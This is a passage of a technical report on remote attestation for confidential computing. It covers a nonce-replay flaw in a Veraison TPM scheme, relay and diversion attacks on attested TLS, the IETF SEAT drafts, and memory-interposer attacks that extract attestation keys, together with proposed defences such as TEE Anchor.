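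Sokolov first extended four of the TPM's registers, once each. The first three received hashes of the labels "firmware-v1", "bootloader-v1" and "kernel-v1", which stood in for real software. The fourth received the hash of the outcome that an agent had recorded. With $m_i$ for each of these hashes and $0^{32}$ for the 32 zero bytes in an empty register, the calculation was:

$$r_i = H(0^{32} \,\|\, m_i), \qquad d = H(r_1 \,\|\, r_2 \,\|\, r_3 \,\|\, r_4)$$

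The single digest *d* depends on all four inputs. Sokolov put it in a CoRIM as the reference value, added the public half of the TPM's signing key, and loaded the file into Veraison. Both entries included the TPM's identifier, which the evidence also had to contain.

Sokolov then opened a session, and Veraison replied with a 32-byte nonce. The TPM signed a quote containing the register digest and the nonce. Sokolov submitted it in the binary format of a Veraison scheme called tpm-enacttrust, and Veraison returned a signed EAR. Three versions of the test gave these results:

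| Evidence | Judgement of loaded software | Overall status |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | 2 | Affirming |
| Different outcome in the fourth register | 33 | Contraindicated |
| One byte of the signed quote altered, so the signature fails | 99 | Contraindicated |

The 99 is AR4SI's code for evidence that fails cryptographic validation. The 33 puzzled Sokolov because it lies in the warning band, while the overall status is the more severe "contraindicated". Sokolov left the question for Veraison's maintainers. In the drafts, AR4SI defines 33 for loaded software as the presence of something the verifier does not recognise, which fits a digest that matches no reference value, and EAR allows an overall status stricter than the worst judgement. These rules permit the combination but don't explain why the scheme produces it. A relying party that reads the status would refuse the machine, while one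 that reads only the number might admit it with a warning.

The 33 is also misleading, because an agent's record had changed, not a program, and a single digest over four registers cannot show which of them differed. A larger difficulty for AI agents is that Veraison could detect the changed outcome only because Sokolov had already given it a reference digest that included the right one. An agent's outcomes are usually not known in advance, so a real system would need a trustworthy source to supply a new reference value after each action, or some other way to bind the outcome to the quote.

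### The nonce that nobody compared

The home-made checker had rejected a replayed quote, but Veraison accepted one. Veraison issued a nonce for each session and the TPM signed it, but the tpm-enacttrust scheme checked only the signature and the register digest, not whether the nonce in the quote matched the session's. Someone who had captured one good quote could resubmit it after the machine had been compromised and still get "affirming", as long as the key and reference value had not changed.

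The omission was easy to miss in the result, because Veraison copied the session's nonce into each EAR, and a reader could easily take this as proof that the evidence was recent. Under the EAR draft, the top-level nonce, which the verifier echoes, shows that the result is fresh. A separate, optional nonce from the evidence shows that the evidence is fresh, but the scheme did not extract it.

Veraison's framework leaves the nonce comparison to each scheme. Sokolov read the code of five schemes and found that those for PSA, Arm CCA and AMD SEV-SNP compared the nonces, but the two TPM schemes, tpm-enacttrust and parsec-tpm, did not. Sokolov demonstrated the replay only on tpm-enacttrust, so the finding about parsec-tpm comes from reading the code. Using an emulator does not weaken the result, because the scheme would skip the same comparison for a quote from a real chip. Sokolov describes the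 gap as a missing check in a reference scheme, not a flaw in a production service.

The repair adds one line that makes the scheme pass on the quote's nonce as a claim, and a short policy that sets the overall status to contraindicated if that claim differs from the session's nonce. The policy must first convert between two text encodings of bytes, because identical nonces could otherwise look different. With both parts installed, Sokolov submitted the same quote to two sessions. The result was affirming in the quote's own session and contraindicated in the other. However, the policy doesn't change the judgement of loaded software, so a relying party that looked only at that value would still be fooled by a replayed quote.

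Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a Veraison contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds replay tests, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the policy. On Sokolov's account, exposing the nonce without comparing it would not stop a replay, so operators of the TPM scheme still have to install the comparison themselves.

### Trustee and TrustMee

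Trustee, another open-source verifier, belongs to the Confidential Containers project, which runs packaged applications inside TEEs. It follows the same RATS roles as Veraison, with one service to appraise evidence and another to supply reference values. Both verifiers have a plug-in for each platform, and the number of platforms grows faster than the number of chip makers. For example, Trustee treats Intel's TDX on an ordinary server and TDX behind Microsoft Azure's virtual TPM as two platforms, and does the same for AMD's SEV-SNP.

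*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to this design. Operators have to update the verifier for every new platform, and each plug-in runs as ordinary code inside the verifier while reading data that an attacker may have written. A bug in the plug-in for an obscure device could therefore compromise verdicts on every other device.

The alternative, TrustMee, builds on Trustee and has the evidence identify the code that checks it. The verifier downloads this code as WebAssembly, a portable program format, and runs it in a sandbox that limits what it can access. A dishonest attester could supply code that approves everything, so TrustMee hashes the code and treats the hash as one more measurement, which a policy can compare with a list of approved versions. The signed EAR also includes the hash and, if the code is signed, the signer's public key, so the relying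 party can see which code checked the evidence.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built such components for SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX, and for two kinds of software evidence that Trustee does not support. Once running, TrustMee was as fast as Trustee's own code for TDX and SGX. For SEV-SNP it added less than 3 milliseconds when the host handled the cryptography.

TrustMee would make it easier to support an uncommon device, and its sandbox should keep a bug in one component from spreading to others. But TrustMee still depends on someone approving each version of the code, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that approved code checks its own platform's evidence correctly. The Veraison replay flaw occurred because the TPM scheme left out a comparison when checking evidence. Its signature and digest checks worked, and it did nothing that a sandbox would block. An approved WebAssembly component could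 have the same flaw.

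## Extracted keys and attacks on attested connections, 2023–2026

Sokolov found Veraison's missing nonce comparison by running the software and reading its code. The Attestation SIG looked for flaws in protocol designs, which even correct implementations share, through a formal specification project led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, one of the critics of the RATS architecture.

### What a symbolic proof assumes

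Sardar's analyses of attested connections use ProVerif, a program for symbolic analysis. A researcher describes what each participant sends and checks, and states the properties that should hold. ProVerif tries to prove each property or find a sequence of messages that violates it. The attacker in the model controls the network and can read, block, alter and replay any message. Cryptography in the model is perfect, so nobody can forge a signature or decrypt a message without the key, but the researcher can choose to give the attacker a key. A proof therefore covers only the parts of the system that the researcher modelled, and it can't rule out a coding error or a probe on the memory bus.

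*Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, modelled provisioning, initialization and the attestation protocol for both Arm CCA and Intel TDX. Related work had modelled only the protocol. Once the model included initialization, TDX failed on integrity, freshness and secrecy, assuming that users trust only the components on Intel's list of those they must trust. This result shows that the list is insufficient, but it is not a working attack on a TDX machine. Two of the four researchers worked at Arm, a competitor of Intel, but they published their models, and a team at Intel has adopted them.

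### Tying evidence to a connection

A valid report shows that some machine is running the expected program. A client that is about to send data also needs to know that its connection ends inside that machine. Attested TLS is meant to supply this link, and it has to fit around the TLS handshake:

1. The client sends a nonce and a public key-exchange value, $g^x$.
2. The server replies with its own nonce and value, $g^y$. Both sides calculate the shared secret $g^{xy}$ and derive handshake keys from it.
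3. The server sends its certificate and signs the handshake so far with the matching private key.
4. The two sides confirm the exchange and derive application keys, which encrypt the actual data.

The server can prepare its evidence before the handshake, as in Intel's RA-TLS, produce it during the handshake, or send it afterwards. *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar and Jones, 2026) classifies these designs as pre-, intra- and post-handshake attestation.

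Two kinds of attack exploit a weak link between attestation evidence and the connection. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the client from its intended server to another. In a relay attack, the client accepts evidence from a machine other than the one it is connected to.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a 2026 AsiaCCS paper, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found diversion attacks on RA-TLS and on an intra-handshake design from an IETF draft. Both designs put evidence where TLS normally puts the server's certificate. A certificate names the server, while the evidence describes only its hardware and software, so an attacker can redirect the client to any server that runs the same program in a TEE. If all of those servers are sound, the same program still receives the data, though perhaps in another country. But a single compromised TEE anywhere endangers every client.

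*Insights from formal analysis* (Sardar, 2025) reports that both designs protected the integrity of the evidence and the secrecy of the attestation and TLS keys. The IETF design also guaranteed freshness, which an interoperable version of RA-TLS did not. Neither design authenticated the server or bound the evidence to any of the connection's keys.

### Seven mechanisms

The lack of binding was the subject of a follow-up paper for the ESORICS conference. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, began from a version of the intra-handshake design with the diversion attacks already repaired, and looked for relay attacks. A TEE's signed report has a field that the software inside can fill as it likes, and designers use this field to tie the report to a connection. The researchers tested seven choices of content:

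| Content of the field | Known use |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, at first |
| Separate attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message | – |
| Server's TLS public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, the SIG's prototype, Meta's updated specification |
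| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Version 06 of the IETF draft |

The test for each was whether a piece of evidence *e* belongs to exactly one connection. If the client accepts *e* on a connection with key *x*, and the server issued *e* on a connection with key *y*, the keys must be the same:

$$\forall e, x, y:\ \text{Client}(e, x) \wedge \text{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

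Sardar and colleagues defined this goal for the shared secret, the client's handshake key and the client's application key. Each key depends on more of the handshake than the one before, so a design that binds evidence to the application key also binds it to the other two. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, March 2026) reported that every mechanism analysed had failed to meet the goal even for the shared secret.

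If the field holds only the client's nonce, an attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine machine, collect the evidence and present it on their own connection. The attack is harder if the field also holds the server's public key, because the attacker must first obtain the matching private key to sign the handshake.

The researchers' proposed repair binds the evidence to the client's handshake key by adding a cryptographic value to the evidence and changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. But that key encrypts only the client's closing handshake message. The client encrypts its data with the application key, which does not yet exist when the server sends its evidence. Sardar believes that no intra-handshake design can bind evidence to the application key without breaking other properties of TLS.

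The alternative is to finish an ordinary handshake and attest afterwards. Sardar and Reddy (2026) propose doing this with exported authenticators, an existing TLS feature. The client sends a request over the finished connection, and the server answers with a certificate, a signature and the evidence, tied to key material from that connection. The binding technique has formal proofs, but in March 2026 the attestation part did not.

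This approach also has practical drawbacks. Sardar and Jones found only one open-source reference implementation of exported authenticators, and it was partial. Browsers do not expose the key material, and the method fails when a proxy such as Cloudflare's ends the TLS connection before it reaches the TEE. An application must also wait for the extra exchange to finish before sending its data. The method suits server-to-server connections where one operator controls both ends.

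### CVE-2026-33697 and the replies to it

The researchers told the developers of Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation in confidential virtual machines, about the relay attack on 7 October 2025. The flaw entered the public vulnerability catalogue on 26 March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos* (2026), the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware, and no patch existed at publication. The attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a transient execution attack, which exploits the processor's speculative work.

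In *TLS and TEEs*, the Cocos AI developers' reply, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding but argue that the protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE. They concede that its security shouldn't depend on that one assumption, and they plan to adopt the researchers' repair and then look into post-handshake attestation. They expect the repair to prevent the relay attack, but the researchers themselves are less optimistic about binding to the handshake key.

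This condition is hard to meet because Cocos AI creates a new key for each connection and the attacker needs it while the client is still waiting. An attacker who can read that key from a TEE's memory may also be able to read the customer's data there, so the relay matters more if the key leaks some other way. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point to faulty random numbers as one possibility. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, and a key made from such values might be predictable. They do not claim that this happened in any attested TLS product.

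Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp data for AI features, was more exposed at first because it put only the client's TLS nonce in the report. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed the system without finding the relay attack, and Sardar notes that the review used no formal methods. Meta's updated specification adds the public key. On 29 July, Edgeless Systems acknowledged in an advisory that Contrast was vulnerable to relay attacks. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered both products vulnerable.

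The SIG's prototype implemented the IETF draft and had the same flaw. The prototype's repository was archived on 22 July 2026, and the draft was withdrawn the next day.

Sardar and colleagues count more than a dozen published entries against intra-handshake attestation, some rated above 9, for different kinds of fault. Cocos AI has two advisories rated 9.1. One concerns code that accepted AMD evidence with the binding field empty or missing, and the other concerns only the Intel path. Contrast's critical advisory is about generated policies that failed to detect some substituted software images, which has little to do with TLS. These look like coding errors, and moving attestation to after the handshake would not by itself fix them. Most of the entries rated between 7.4 and 7.8 describe the relay flaw in the protocol, though one rated 7.4 describes a diversion attack. The count includes the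 relay flaw more than once because the European vulnerability database has its own entry for the same CVE.

Some vendors objected to headlines that called confidential computing broken. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the failure was in one way of combining attestation with TLS, not in the hardware or attestation itself. This is a fair reading of the research. Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells an alternative that attests each TEE first, gives it a shared secret if it passes, and builds the connection from that secret. But the secret has to reach the right TEE over some channel, and that channel needs its own link to the evidence. An attacker who can extract a TLS key might also be able to extract the shared secret.

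### A revised draft and an undecided working group

The IETF formed a working group for this problem, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), in October 2025. Its charter allows new TLS extensions but no changes to existing TLS messages or the way TLS derives keys. At the group's first meeting, in November, the responsible area director said that nothing was excluded yet, according to minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*.

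In January 2026 several people who wrote the draft they later withdrew, including the Veraison maintainers Fossati and Deshpande, posted a successor, usually called early attestation. In *Early Attestation is Broken*, Sardar (2026) complained that the proposal was outside the charter yet got two-thirds of an upcoming meeting, while the organisers refused a slot for the post-handshake design. In their March slides, in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport*, the chairs confirmed that the initial proposal was out of scope and added that its authors had since revised it. The researchers' own repair also appears to be out of scope, because it changes an existing TLS message.

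The authors' defence is in the August version. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, put a new value in the evidence, calculated from both sides' opening messages and the server's public key:

$$b = F\big(F(0,\ H(\text{ClientHello} \ldots \text{ServerHello})),\ H(pk_{server})\big)$$

*H* is a hash function and *F* is a standard TLS function for deriving values. They claim that evidence from one connection will fail on any other connection, even with an attacker in the middle. They also recommend using ordinary certificates alongside attestation, which addresses diversion.

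The claim looks plausible when the TLS software runs entirely inside the TEE. An attacker who forwards the genuine server's key-exchange value gets a matching *b* but can't calculate the shared secret, and one who substitutes a different value changes *b*. The claim is harder to defend in a split installation, where the TLS software runs on the host and only the private key is in the TEE. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised host could then run the handshake itself and ask the TEE to sign the value it needs. They answer that a properly built TEE checks the value against the key it holds, and that the key never leaves the TEE. Cocos AI relied on the same assumption.

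Sardar and colleagues reject the new value because it contains no shared secret, but it is not among their seven mechanisms. Sheffer and colleagues write that their own design still needs formal validation, and Nathanael Ritz, another SEAT participant, has been working on an analysis of it.

SEAT has not chosen between the designs. By 24 October 2026 it had adopted only a document on goals and use cases, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. Early attestation, in its eighth version, and the post-handshake proposal were still individual drafts. The chairs intend to judge proposals against the adopted document. A June version of that document, the IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), calls binding to the connection "paramount", cites the CVE, and treats attestation as an addition to normal authentication.

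### Attestation keys taken from memory

All these designs assume that the chip's attestation key stays secret. In 2025 researchers published several physical attacks that defeat TEEs, including WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that in Battering RAM and TEE.fail, the attacker places a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM uses an interposer that its inventors describe as low-cost to make several addresses lead to one memory location. TEE.fail records the encrypted data passing to and from newer DDR5 memory.

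Both attacks exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches long enough can work out secrets from these repetitions. Intel's older SGX for consumer chips varied the encryption on every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

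According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail extracted the complete provisioning certification key on Intel TDX. Intel certifies this key, and the machine's attestation signatures depend on it. On AMD's SEV-SNP, TEE.fail bypassed a feature that hides ciphertext, which again exposed virtual machines to attacks that infer secrets from the ciphertext. Those secrets could include the TLS keys that a relay attacker needs.

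With an extracted Intel key, an attacker can forge a report containing the expected measurement, up-to-date firmware versions, the verifier's nonce and the attacker's own TLS key. The signature is valid and the certificates chain to Intel's published root key, so a correctly implemented verifier will accept the report. Post-handshake attestation doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can produce evidence for whichever connection the client has opened. The forgery works until Intel identifies the chip whose key was extracted and revokes its certificate, and the verifier receives notice of the revocation.

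Intel and AMD issued announcements about WireTap, but neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has a CVE. Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores across the field and conclude that attested TLS is one of its weakest parts. The comparison is unreliable because an attack that can extract Intel's attestation keys has no score. Sakurai considers a full fix unrealistic for now because it requires new memory-encryption hardware. AMD has introduced mitigations for some memory attacks, and Intel proposes Platform Ownership Endorsements, certificates in which a machine's owner vouches for it.

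### Proof of who holds the machine

An interposer requires access to the machine, so a verifier could guard against one by accepting only machines in places it trusts. TEE Anchor, which Sakurai developed at the Japanese company Acompany, recognises these machines by the unique identifier that each processor reports. The organisation that runs a machine checks the identifier against the chip maker's certificates, then signs its own certificate for the identifier. A verifier appraises the evidence as usual, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

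A stolen key does not defeat this comparison, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. An attacker who extracts a key from a machine at home can forge reports only for that machine, and the organisation never signed a certificate for that machine. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, adding 36% to the normal verification time, and about 5.5 milliseconds on SGX. The prototype also handles SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, though the CCA test used an emulator. Intel's endorsements work in much the same way but cover only SGX and TDX. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) relies on TPMs and reports measured quote times of 300 to 550 milliseconds.

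TEE Anchor moves trust to the organisation's physical security. This is reasonable for a bank checking its own servers, but a cloud customer would often have to trust the provider again. An employee with an interposer could extract a key from a certified machine, and so could someone who had the machine before the organisation bought it. Sakurai excludes insiders and tampered hardware from the threat model.

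Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor mitigates diversion and relay attacks, but this assumes that TLS keys leak only through physical attacks, and the CVE also lists side channels and transient execution. Securing the building does not stop software attacks on attestation keys either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the secret seed from which the chip's attestation key is derived. An attacker who did this on a certified server could forge reports with that server's identifier, and TEE Anchor would accept them until the organisation noticed and revoked the certificate.
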